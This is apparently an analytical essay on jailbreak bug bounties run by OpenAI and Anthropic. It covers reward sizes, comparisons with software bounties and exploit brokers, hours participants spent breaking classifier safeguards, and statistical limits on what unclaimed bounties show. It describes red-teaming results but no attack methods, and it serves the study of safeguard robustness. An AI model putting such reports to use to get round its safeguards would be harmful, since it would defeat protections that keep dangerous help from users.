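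The increase applied to both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.5 programme had been open for eleven weeks, and OpenAI said it would keep the original scope. The reward therefore doubled between April and July for the same advertised task.

This counts against the idea that the target had become harder, though not decisively. OpenAI may have strengthened GPT-5.5's safeguards after April, or it may have learned from eleven weeks of failed attempts that they were stronger than it had thought. The original $25,000 was only for the first finder, so raising the reward for GPT-5.5 suggests that nobody had claimed it, but OpenAI might equally have decided to pay a second finder.

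NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* attributed the increase to safety becoming more important as models become more capable. That reasonably explains the reward for GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.5 had presumably not become much more capable in eleven weeks. OpenAI might still pay more for a GPT-5.5 jailbreak if it expected the same prompt to work on GPT-5.6.

Recruitment most easily explains why the reward rose for both models. OpenAI was turning a temporary bounty into a permanent programme with rolling applications, and Anthropic was already offering $35,000 to people with much the same skills. Wang and colleagues had also found that Google's reward increase redirected the attention of veteran researchers and attracted new top researchers. However, GPT-5.5 had only 18 days left in the programme, so OpenAI may instead have chosen $50,000 because GPT-5.6 was harder to break,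 then applied it to both models to keep the rules simple.

Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to choose between these explanations. If the models had become harder to break, participants should have found fewer partial or full jailbreaks per hour before the increase, while about the same people were searching. If OpenAI was responding to greater danger, its rewards should rise with each model's biological knowledge, even when discovery rates stay the same. If it was trying to recruit more participants, the relevant records are applications and hours spent searching after July, especially by experienced people who had ignored the $25,000 offer.

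A lack of claims in the 18 days between the increase and the close of testing would be weak evidence that a jailbreak costs more than $50,000 to find. Someone who worked on GPT-5.5 for eight hours on each of those days would have put in 144 hours. If a search takes 200 hours on average, that person would have had only about a 51% chance of success.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, offers another partial test. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so if rewards follow difficulty, the reward for Astra should be above $50,000. But Astra is also more capable, so a larger reward would fit equally well with the explanation that rewards follow danger. An unchanged reward would be more informative, because it would count against both explanations. The public may never see the figure, because OpenAI has promised only to tell its researchers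 about changes in scope.

### Comparison with OpenAI's software rewards

OpenAI pays more for the worst flaws in its software than for a universal jailbreak. It raised its top software bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported another increase in November 2026. The new maximum is 3.4 times the jailbreak reward.

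That maximum combines several bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives an example that starts with $100,000 for an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 if the feature is new and by 1.15 if the report is very good. A researcher in the highest loyalty tier would receive $171,925, which implies a further multiplier of 1.15. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, OpenAI offered this figure as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone.

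More typical rewards are closer to the price of a jailbreak. The base reward for a critical flaw is at most $30,000, so a universal jailbreak pays its finder more than most critical software flaws do. In an example from Clubic, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577 with bonuses, almost the same as a jailbreak.

OpenAI would have paid $6,500 for that flaw under its old rules. The new rules raised the payout about eightfold, but they did not make the flaw eight times as hard to find. The company also promised to make up the difference for people it had paid in the previous 30 days. That extra money can't have influenced how long they searched.

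Payouts can also fall far below the maximum. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats, though it gives the same kind of flaw as an example of what could earn the top reward. The jailbreak programmes have similar discretion, so a $50,000 offer doesn't mean a typical finder receives $50,000.

OpenAI's other safety programme pays much less, with a top reward of $7,500 according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI (2026) opened it to the public in March to reward reports of ways to abuse its products that are not ordinary security flaws. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in its private bounties.

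### Why exploit brokers pay more

OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is about the price of a cheap exploit. Crowdfense offers the same amount for an attack on a home router, and governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most exploits in the mid-2010s. Phones are the extreme case, and Crowdfense's top iPhone offer of $7 million is 140 times OpenAI's reward.

Phone exploits earn more than universal jailbreaks, probably in part because they are harder to find. At $75 an hour, $50,000 pays for 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work by one person, whereas an attack on a modern phone can take a team a year or more to develop. Reported times for jailbreaks are much shorter. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants found one universal jailbreak of an earlier Anthropic safeguard in about 100 hours, which would cost about $7,500 at the same rate.

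But jailbreak rewards would probably be lower even if jailbreaks were just as hard to find, because the finder has few other places to sell them. There is no public sign of an exploit broker offering to buy them. The closest to an outside buyer is 0DIN, which runs its own bounty and tests models against the techniques it collects. OpenAI can therefore set its reward without worrying about a published rival offer of millions, whereas Apple has to consider that a researcher could sell an iPhone attack to Crowdfense.

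Exploit brokers have good reasons not to buy jailbreaks. A government that buys a phone exploit may be able to use it secretly for years, but a jailbreak of Claude or ChatGPT runs on the developer's computers, where the company can watch for suspicious accounts and update its classifiers for every user at once. Anthropic mentions both measures as defences it would use outside its February challenge. A buyer who expected to lose access after a few weeks would pay little for a jailbreak, however long it had taken to find.

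A jailbreak is also valuable only if the model is better than what the buyer can get elsewhere. An intelligence service with its own biologists and software experts gains less from a chatbot's answers than an amateur does, but the amateur has less money. A phone exploit, by contrast, gives the intelligence service private messages that its experts could not produce themselves.

These reasons explain the gap with brokers better than the gap with OpenAI's own software rewards. ChatGPT's software also runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can repair a flaw as quickly as it can update a classifier. The software rewards may be higher partly because criminals would pay for access to customers' accounts and chats. OpenAI may also gain more from a software report, because a repair normally closes the flaw for good, while blocking one jailbreak may leave many others.

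OpenAI's rules for its public safety programme support the second explanation. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company's goal as "to reward for bug fixes", and a report must describe a problem that OpenAI can solve with a clear set of steps. If jailbreaks seldom qualify, each report is more useful for measuring the safeguard than for fixing it, and a developer needs only a few measurements for each version of a model.

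0DIN claims it had eleven working jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 before another researcher's attack made headlines. If that is right, Anthropic would have gained little protection by buying and blocking just one of them. Some of the eleven may have been narrow, and 0DIN benefits from the impression that models are easy to break.

The harm a jailbreak can do to the developer's business is a poor guide to its price. According to 0DIN, the published attack on Fable 5 helped cause the model's withdrawal from all customers worldwide. Even a short withdrawal must have cost Anthropic far more than $35,000. The company can still pay that little because a finder who wants money has no obvious way, short of extortion, to collect a share of the loss.

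Private buyers of jailbreaks may still exist. People traded software exploits for about fifteen years before Zerodium published its price list, and in 2007 Miller could find no public record of what they cost. If somebody is privately paying more than $50,000 for jailbreaks, the most skilled finders may never apply to the developers' programmes, leaving the rewards to people who could not find a higher-paying buyer or did not want one.

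## How long participants took to break the safeguards

Anthropic's jailbreak bounties are the best documented. The company has published results from several of them and estimates of the hours participants worked, so we can compare effort with results.

### The 2024 prototype

About 800 people applied to attack the prototype classifiers in 2024, and Anthropic invited 405 participants. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored the written applications for effort, skill and ethics. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some hunted for bugs full time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers.

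Participants submitted 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, mostly because they were invalid or concerned the wrong subject. Nine reports included answers to seven or more of the ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none included all ten. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report included more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports.

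Even the partial successes were weaker than their scores indicate. Participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once, so they could tailor their answers to the grader. Some of the highest-scoring answers contained enough technical vocabulary to satisfy the grader but too little detail for anyone to act on.

The ten questions also varied in difficulty. More than 30 reports got an acceptable answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest. A universal jailbreak has to succeed on every question, so the time needed to find one depends heavily on the hardest few. Somebody might have won the $15,000 if the questions had been different.

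Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 to participants for answering a survey about their hours. The other $92,000 comes to about $20 an hour for an estimated 4,720 hours of work. Someone who valued their time at $75 an hour would have done badly on average, so many participants probably valued theirs at less or worked partly for interest or experience.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the participants in this bounty never attacked those classifiers.

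### Counting the hours

Nobody timed the participants, so Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours worked from usage logs. They divided time into equal periods, counted a participant as working throughout any period in which that person sent at least one query, and added up the lengths of these periods.

The result depends on how long a period is. Suppose a tester sends queries at 9:01, 9:03 and 9:20. With five-minute periods, the queries fall in two periods and count as 10 minutes of work. With half-hour periods, they count as 30 minutes. Neither figure is obviously right, because the tester may have spent the gap planning the next attempt or taking a break.

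To choose the length, Sharma and colleagues paid active participants $50 each to report their hours, and told them that the payment didn't depend on the answer. They received 69 replies and picked the length that best matched the reported total. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as participants' memories. They also warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

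They also tested the method by fitting it to some of the replies and predicting the rest. The usual 90% interval was much too narrow. To contain the reported total 90% of the time, they had to use what would normally be a 99.9% interval, which gave the range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious, since it is just below the bottom of that range.

Automated attacks were less of a problem. When Sharma and colleagues removed queries that arrived too fast for a person to send by hand, the total changed by less than 150 hours.

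### The February 2025 challenge

The public challenge produced the first universal jailbreak of a system protected by these classifiers. Anthropic reports that the 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Its chart of results shows that all 339 passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who failed it.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one used a universal jailbreak, two used several separate jailbreaks, and Anthropic judged the fourth's technique borderline, partly because it needed more than trivial changes to work on some questions.

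Anthropic gives the day of the first success but not how many hours participants had worked by then. If their roughly 3,700 total hours were spread evenly over the week, the first success came after about 2,600 to 3,200 of them. The true figure would be lower if the mid-week prize attracted more people later, and higher if many visitors lost interest after the first day or two.

The total hours give a better idea of the difficulty than the date does. The 339 participants spent about 925 hours for each person who passed all eight questions, and 3,700 hours for the one universal jailbreak. Counting the borderline case as universal would halve the 3,700 figure to 1,850, so the estimate depends heavily on one judgement by Anthropic's staff.

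The automated grader introduced smaller errors. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of submissions would have received a different result if graded again, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short.

Anthropic's $55,000 in prizes works out to about $15 per hour that participants worked. Only $30,000 of that was on offer during the challenge, which works out to about $8 an hour.

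### Four safeguards compared

The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues allows a more systematic comparison, because participants attacked four successive safeguards under broadly similar rules. The oldest had separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, the second had one classifier for the whole exchange, and the third added a classifier that needs less compute to screen traffic first. In the final version, which Anthropic built for everyday use, the first check uses the main model's internal activity instead of a separate model.

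The paper's main measure is the discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that succeed on at least six of the eight questions) per thousand queries. The table gives the rates per million queries to avoid very small numbers. The 90% intervals are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Safeguard | Model protected | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries (90% interval) | Reported time to find |
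|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (11 to 30) | 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks |
| One classifier for the exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.6 to 28) | 100 hours for one universal jailbreak |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3.5 to 18) | 33 hours on average for high-risk finds |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.3 to 24) | 30 hours for one high-risk find |

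No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the last two safeguards, although experts outside the bounty found some for the two-stage version. Anthropic achieved the lower rates without refusing more ordinary traffic. The oldest safeguard blocked 0.073% of it, and the later ones blocked 0.036% to 0.050%.

By discovery rate, the final version is the hardest to break, the oldest is the easiest, and the other two are tied. The average time to a find gives a different order. The single classifier comes first with between 50 and 65 hours, the two-stage version second with 33, and the final version third with 30. One of the two finds against the single classifier took 100 hours, and the other must have taken less than 30, because Cunningham and colleagues say that the final version's 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any of the four safeguards.

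The final version ranks first again by shortest time, but the shortest time tends to fall as the number of finds grows, even if difficulty stays the same. If finds take 30 hours on average at a constant rate, the quickest of 13 will take only about 2.3 hours on average. The final version had one find, so its shortest time is also its average, and the long minimum adds little to the fact that there was only one find.

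The average time is also a poor measure because it covers only people who succeeded. Participants reported how long an attack had taken when they submitted it, so the average leaves out the hours of people who never had anything to submit.

In the earlier example, where everyone gives up after 20 hours, the few winners take about ten hours on average. If the developer makes the system twice as hard to break, half as many people will win, but their average will still be about ten hours. When success is rare, the winners' average is roughly half the time at which people give up. The averages of 27 to 33 hours are what we would expect if most participants stopped after about 60 hours, whichever safeguard they were attacking.

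Cunningham and colleagues prefer the discovery rate because they expect the other measures to depend much more on how heavily people attacked each system.

### Discovery rates from a handful of finds

The discovery rate corrects for the amount of effort, but it can't make up for how few finds there were. Suppose that the final version was exactly as easy to break as the oldest safeguard. At 18.7 finds per million queries, 198,000 queries should produce about 3.7 finds. The chance of none is then

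*e*^−3.7 ≈ 2.5%,

and the chance of exactly one is

3.7 × *e*^−3.7 ≈ 9.1%.

So one find or none would still occur about 12% of the time. That rises to about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the oldest safeguard's rate, which is estimated from 13 finds. The result favours the final version, but falls some way short of the evidence researchers usually want before calling a difference real.

The evidence for the single classifier is weaker. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic wrote that this classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The two rates do differ by that much, but participants found only 2 attacks against the newer safeguard and 13 against the older one. If the two were equally hard to break, participants would have found two or fewer attacks against the newer one about 25% of the time.

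Participants found eight attacks in 993,000 queries against the three newer safeguards combined, or about 8 per million, compared with 18.7 per million for the oldest. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's later safeguards were harder to break as a group, but there is almost no evidence about which of them was best.

These calculations assume the finds were independent, but they probably weren't. One person may submit several versions of the same idea, or several people may notice the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that many universal jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses. If the 13 finds against the oldest safeguard came from only five or six separate ideas, the evidence for an improvement is considerably weaker.

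### What a query count measures

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 hours of work from the logs, using five-minute periods of activity. The 198,000 queries therefore averaged about 114 an hour, or nine to ten per active period. Someone reading the answers carefully would struggle to keep up that pace, so software probably sent many of the queries. A tester who automates a search can send a hundred times as many queries as one who thinks for an hour before each attempt, without working any harder.

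Anthropic also changed the rules partway through. Participants attacking the two older safeguards spent credits on queries, while those attacking the two newer ones had free access. People who don't have to ration their queries will probably send more of them for each idea they try. If free access doubled the number of queries per hour of thought, a safeguard as weak as the oldest would have about 9 finds per million queries, almost the same as the two-stage version's rate. The single classifier also had a rate of about 9 under the old rules, which is evidence against free access explaining the two-stage version's lower rate, but the evidence is weak because it is based on only two finds.

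Other changes could have raised or lowered the discovery rate. Participants attacking the newer safeguards received sample questions and the grading criteria, which Cunningham and colleagues say improved the submissions. Better submissions should raise the rate. But Anthropic also reduced its payments for attacks that worked on fewer questions and increased them for universal jailbreaks. Someone whose attack worked on six questions then had less reason to submit it, and unsubmitted attacks weren't counted.

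Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions. In the 2024 bounty, the easiest question had more than seven times as many successful reports as the hardest, so replacing questions could have changed the discovery rate without any change to the classifiers.

To exclude people who were using the free model for ordinary work, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. This rule may also exclude a few skilled testers whose attempts seldom set off the classifiers, which would make the safeguards look slightly easier to break than they were.

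### Winners' hours and everybody's hours

The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the final version reported 30 hours of work, and all the participants together worked on that version for about 1,736 hours. At $75 an hour, the winner's time was worth $2,250 and the group's was worth about $130,000.

The second figure is the better estimate of what it costs a typical participant to find such an attack, because it includes the failures. It is still very uncertain, since it rests on one find in 1,736 hours. The 90% interval for the average time runs from about 370 to 34,000 hours, or $27,000 to $2.5 million. The top reward at the time was $35,000, near the bottom of that range, and it was for a universal jailbreak, which this attack was not.

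We can make a rougher estimate for the oldest safeguard by assuming that participants also sent it 114 queries an hour. Its 695,000 queries would then have taken about 6,100 hours, or roughly 470 hours for each high-risk find and 1,500 hours for each universal jailbreak. The four people who found universal jailbreaks reported an average of 27 hours. The gap between the estimated and reported hours is even larger if participants sent fewer queries per hour when they had to use credits.

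Neither number is necessarily what a determined attacker would have to spend. Dividing the total hours by the number of finds treats the participants as equally skilled, but a few experts may have found most of the attacks. If two people made all 13 finds against the oldest safeguard, their own hours would be a much better measure of their effort than the group average. This would matter a great deal for Schechter's cost to break, which depends on the cheapest attacker. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing each participant's hours and finds from its logs, including those of participants who found nothing.

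The total hours also allow a cautious comparison with the 2024 prototype. Nine reports on the prototype succeeded on at least seven of ten questions, which is close to the later standard of six out of eight. That is about one per 520 hours, against one in 1,736 hours for the final version. Taken at face value, Anthropic had made such an attack more than three times as hard to find, while cutting refusals of ordinary traffic from 44% to 0.05%. But a gap this large would have about a 20% chance of occurring even if the two systems were equally hard to break. The participants also faced different questions and models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the length of the periods they used to estimate hours.

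Later results from the ongoing programme could narrow these intervals, but Anthropic has published little about them. According to its *Risk Report*, an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025, and the top payment in February 2026 was $45,000, more than the $35,000 in the programme's March terms. Anthropic has learned of jailbreaks through the programme and from other testers, and has fixed all but the most recent. Its description of the programme omits the total hours and the number of jailbreaks found, so outsiders can't calculate a discovery rate from it.

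### Times reported in 2026

Developers also publish some results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers safeguards against help with cyberattacks, which work much like the biological ones. Anthropic expects them to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. Having one expert at a time work around the clock for three days at $150 an hour would cost $10,800, less than a third of what Anthropic pays for a universal jailbreak in biology. The company evidently doesn't expect its cyber safeguards to be very expensive for the best attackers to break.

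SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports on a bounty for breaking those safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task, or one per 500 hours.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5. However, that jailbreak got answers to single questions, while Anthropic's test tasks could involve long sequences of actions, such as breaking into a target system. The result therefore doesn't mean that the institute's testers could have done what bounty participants failed to do in 1,000 hours just as quickly.

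The same institute's work on OpenAI's models is a closer comparison because its testers did find universal jailbreaks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, they developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI provided, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the institute finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, and that some of these jailbreaks took only hours to develop.

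The six hours a team of experts took can't be compared directly with the 30 hours a bounty winner reported. The winner is the one person who succeeded out of perhaps a hundred or more, so the 30 hours reflect luck as well as skill. The institute chose its testers before anyone knew whether they would succeed, so their six hours are a fairer estimate of the average time similar testers would need. That estimate is still rough, because under the constant-rate model a first success after six hours is consistent with an average of anything from 2 to 117 hours.

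The time needed to jailbreak a model depends as much on the subject of the forbidden requests as on who is attacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that it took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A single time for a whole model could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few dangerous subjects.

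Developers are also changing what they count as a break. In the summary of its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. It links that phrase to the severity scale it drafted for cyber jailbreaks, on which a universal jailbreak could fall short of critical if existing tools already did most of what it allowed. The summary doesn't give the number of hours spent looking, so the result can't be compared with the 1,000 hours that participants spent on Fable 5.

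## What an unclaimed bounty shows

When a bounty ends without a winner, the hours people spent trying still limit how easy the system can be to break. Doctors face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not yet happened. In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a death was still possible, and they recommended a simple rule. If more than 30 patients have had an operation without a given complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that its risk is below 1%.

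### The rule of three

The rule also applies to hours of searching. If a group finds attacks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding nothing in *N* hours is

*e*^(−*rN*).

The chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when *r* × *N* is about 3. At any higher rate, the group would have found something more than 95% of the time. A null result (a test that ends with no qualifying attack) therefore puts the discovery rate below 3/*N* with 95% confidence, which means that finding an attack takes at least *N*/3 hours on average.

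Participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final safeguard that Cunningham and colleagues tested, so the average time to find one is at least about 580 hours. For the 2024 prototype, the minimum is 1,000 hours based on Anthropic's headline figure of 3,000 hours, or about 1,570 based on the best estimate of 4,720.

These estimates are censored because the search stopped before it succeeded. The true average might be 2,000 hours or 2 million. The minimum rises only in proportion to the hours searched, so a developer who wants to claim at least 10,000 hours per find needs 30,000 hours of failed attempts.

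*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same limit for aircraft software, which must often have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should give even odds that it will fail within the next *t* hours. An engineer relying on this evidence alone would have to watch the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect another billion hours without failure. Similarly, someone who knew only about the 1,736 failed hours should give even odds that another 1,736 would produce a universal jailbreak.

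The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of discovery but not on the number of flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a fuzzer, a tool that automatically tests a program with many generated inputs. If it runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, the number of remaining flaws is unclear. The program might have one flaw that takes 200 hours to find on average, or 100 flaws that take 20,000 hours each. Either way, the fuzzer would take 200 hours on average to find its first flaw. But fixing that flaw would leave none in one program and 99 in the other. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, treats the assurance that such a campaign provides as an open research problem.

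### When hours are not alike

The rule assumes that every hour of searching has the same chance of success. In the 2024 bounty, 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, or 26 hours each on average. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 60 hours of groundwork and then another 100 hours on average. If everyone gave up after 26 hours, no one could find it. The rule would then give a minimum of 1,570 hours per find, although someone who kept going would need only 160 on average.

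On the other hand, short searches by many people may be better than long searches by a few. Maillart and colleagues found that doubling the number of researchers in a software bounty programme multiplied the number of flaws reported by about 2.1. They think each researcher has a particular set of skills and finds it much harder to continue after finding the flaws those skills suit. They therefore advise programmes to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping successful ones.

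If jailbreaks are similar, 4,720 hours of testing by 183 people test a system better than the same number of hours by 18. Returning participants' hours may also be less productive, because they have already tried their best ideas. But people who returned to Anthropic's bounties in 2025 had also gained experience, so it isn't clear whether their later hours were more or less productive.

A null result also applies only to the version that people attacked. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run can give confidence in the repair. Developers often update their classifiers, and each update might weaken the classifier somewhere else. A developer can reasonably assume that a small update leaves most of the protection intact, but the hours of failed attacks before the update do not prove it.

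### What the reward was worth per hour

The rule of three also gives an upper limit on what participants could expect to earn. Under the participation condition, a reward of *R* dollars attracts a searcher only if *R* × *r* covers the value of an hour of their time. If *r* is at most 3/*N*, the reward is worth at most 3*R*/*N* an hour. This limit is about $60 an hour for the $35,000 reward and 1,736 hours, and $15 an hour for the $15,000 reward and 3,000 hours.

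Participants also received partial awards, which came to about $20 an hour in 2024. So as a group they probably earned more from partial successes than they could have expected from the top prize. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the total paid for the final version.

Both figures are below the $75 an hour that the earlier examples assumed. A searcher who wanted $75 an hour and was no better than the average participant should have stopped, or never started. Those who stayed may have overestimated their chances, accepted less money, or worked out of interest. But an exceptional searcher who needed 50 hours on average would expect $700 an hour from the $35,000 reward, and would have an 86% chance of claiming it within 100 hours. Since nobody claimed it, few such people can have tried for that long, perhaps because they don't exist or were doing something else.

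The $60 figure is an upper limit, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits to be cautious may backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends being "candid" instead and using all the available information about the rate.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a more typical figure. For someone who starts with no opinion, the chance of success in the next hour after *N* failed hours is about 1/*N*. After 1,736 failed hours, another hour's work toward the $35,000 reward is therefore worth about $20. Against earlier safeguards, the two oldest systems in the 2026 paper, participants found five universal jailbreaks in 921,000 queries. At the rate participants queried the final version, that is about one per 1,600 hours, which would make the reward worth a similar amount, about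 $22 an hour.

The same formula shows how much searching a reward can pay for. Suppose searchers start with no opinion, tell each other about their failures, and value their time at *w* dollars an hour. They stop when *R*/*N* falls to *w*, which happens after *R*/*w* hours. By the rule of three, the average search takes at least a third of that time, so it costs at least *R*/3.

With a $35,000 reward and a wage of $75 an hour, the group gives up after about 467 hours. The unclaimed reward then shows that finding a jailbreak takes at least 156 hours, or about $11,700 of work. Under Schechter's assumptions, it would have shown that the cost to break was above $35,000. The bound here is only a third of that because the searchers have to learn how hard the system is as they go. To keep this group searching for 3,000 hours, the developer would have to offer $225,000.

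Anthropic's participants searched for much longer than 467 hours, probably in part because they couldn't see how much time other people had already spent without success. Keeping failures secret may therefore make a null result stronger, because people keep searching after a better-informed group would have stopped.

### The safeguard that outside experts broke

Finding no universal jailbreaks in the final version would not have been surprising even if it were no harder to break than the two oldest systems. At the rate for those systems, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 34% chance of producing none.

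The two-stage version, which came just before it, had a stronger null result. Participants sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreaks. At the older rate, they should have found about 3.1, and the chance of finding none was less than 5%. At the final version's pace, that many queries would take roughly 5,000 hours, so an average participant should need at least 1,650 hours to find a universal jailbreak.

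Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for the system, using substantial effort and automated tools. They thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but don't say who found the jailbreaks.

This does not contradict the 1,650-hour minimum, which describes the average bounty participant, but it does show that the minimum was a poor guide to what the best-equipped attackers could do. Schechter's cost to break depends on whoever can do it most cheaply, so the experts' hours would have been more useful than the participants' for estimating it. Their work could count as substantial effort whether it took 200 hours or 1,000. At $150 an hour, 200 hours would have cost $30,000, which the $35,000 reward would have covered, while 1,000 hours would have cost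 $150,000.

The automated tools make the comparison even harder, because an automated search mostly requires computing and the time to build the tool. Sharma and colleagues found that some bounty participants used language models to develop attacks, but an expert team may have had much better tools.

Experts at an institute or a contractor receive a salary whether or not they find anything, so they can keep searching after a bounty participant would give up. An unclaimed reward therefore doesn't show that salaried attackers would fail. Intelligence services that develop software exploits employ people on the same terms.

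The null results for the two versions are also worded differently. Cunningham and colleagues say that no jailbreak of the two-stage version answered all eight questions in detail "similar" to an unguarded model's, and that no jailbreak of the final version answered them all in even half that detail. A jailbreak that answered all eight in half the detail would disprove the second statement but not the first, so the two-stage version may have passed an easier test.

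They report no outside success against the final version, but they don't say whether the same experts attacked it. If nobody with those experts' tools tried, the final version may be no harder for such people to break than the two-stage version was.

### People a bounty misses

Developers choose who may take part, and this can exclude the people most likely to succeed. Sharma and colleagues chose their participants partly for ethical judgement, which was sensible because the work involved weapons questions, but a malicious attacker would have failed the same check. Similarly, many medical trials exclude the patients who are more likely to be harmed, and so can miss a drug's dangers (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*).

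Selection for experience works the other way, because it removes people who would have added hours with little chance of success. The effect of vetting therefore depends on how well a developer recognises talent from an application form. Maillart and colleagues expected private programmes to have more trouble than public ones, because choosing participants is costly and shrinks the pool.

Some people put off by a non-disclosure agreement may attack the model anyway and publish the result. If the developer bans unapproved attackers, the risk of losing an account also reduces the number of people who look for jailbreaks.

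Claude Fable 5's cyber bounty shows how little a bounty can reveal about jailbreaks found outside it. Participants spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which puts the average time to find one at 330 hours or more. But the bounty would have had the same result even if several of the eleven jailbreaks that 0DIN claims to have had were universal.

A participant with a working jailbreak may also hold it back. Someone who already had a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and guessed that OpenAI would double the reward would have done better to wait if the chance of losing the prize in the meantime was below 50%. Waiting is less attractive if the developer updates the model often, since an update could make the jailbreak worthless.

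### Results that developers don't publish

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the outcome of any of its biology bounties, although one of its long system cards may mention a result. In its July announcement, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), OpenAI raised the reward and confirmed when GPT-5.5 testing would end, but didn't say whether anyone had won.

So outsiders do not know whether there was a null result, and they could not interpret one without knowing how many people took part. OpenAI accepted applicants to the GPT-5.5 bounty on a rolling basis from 23 April to 22 June, and testing ended on 27 July, so participants had between five weeks and three months depending on when they joined. Their combined testing time could be a few hundred hours or many thousands.

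Publishing bounty results selectively would be worse than publishing none. Suppose developers run 20 bounties and participants win ten. If the developers announce all ten unclaimed bounties but only two of the claimed ones, the public will see that ten of 12 went unclaimed and conclude that 83% of safeguards held, when only half did.

Anthropic's record is more credible because it has published failures as well as successes. It reported the universal jailbreak from its February 2025 challenge and the five against the older systems in the 2026 paper. It also reported the experts' success against the two-stage version, an embarrassing result it could have left out.

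### The case for bounties as evidence

Developers still have good reasons to use bounties. Cunningham and colleagues argue that automated tests allow quick improvements, but that relying on them alone may produce a safeguard that succeeds only on those tests. People keep inventing new attacks. The safeguards in the 2026 paper were a response to two kinds of weakness that human testers had found in the previous generation.

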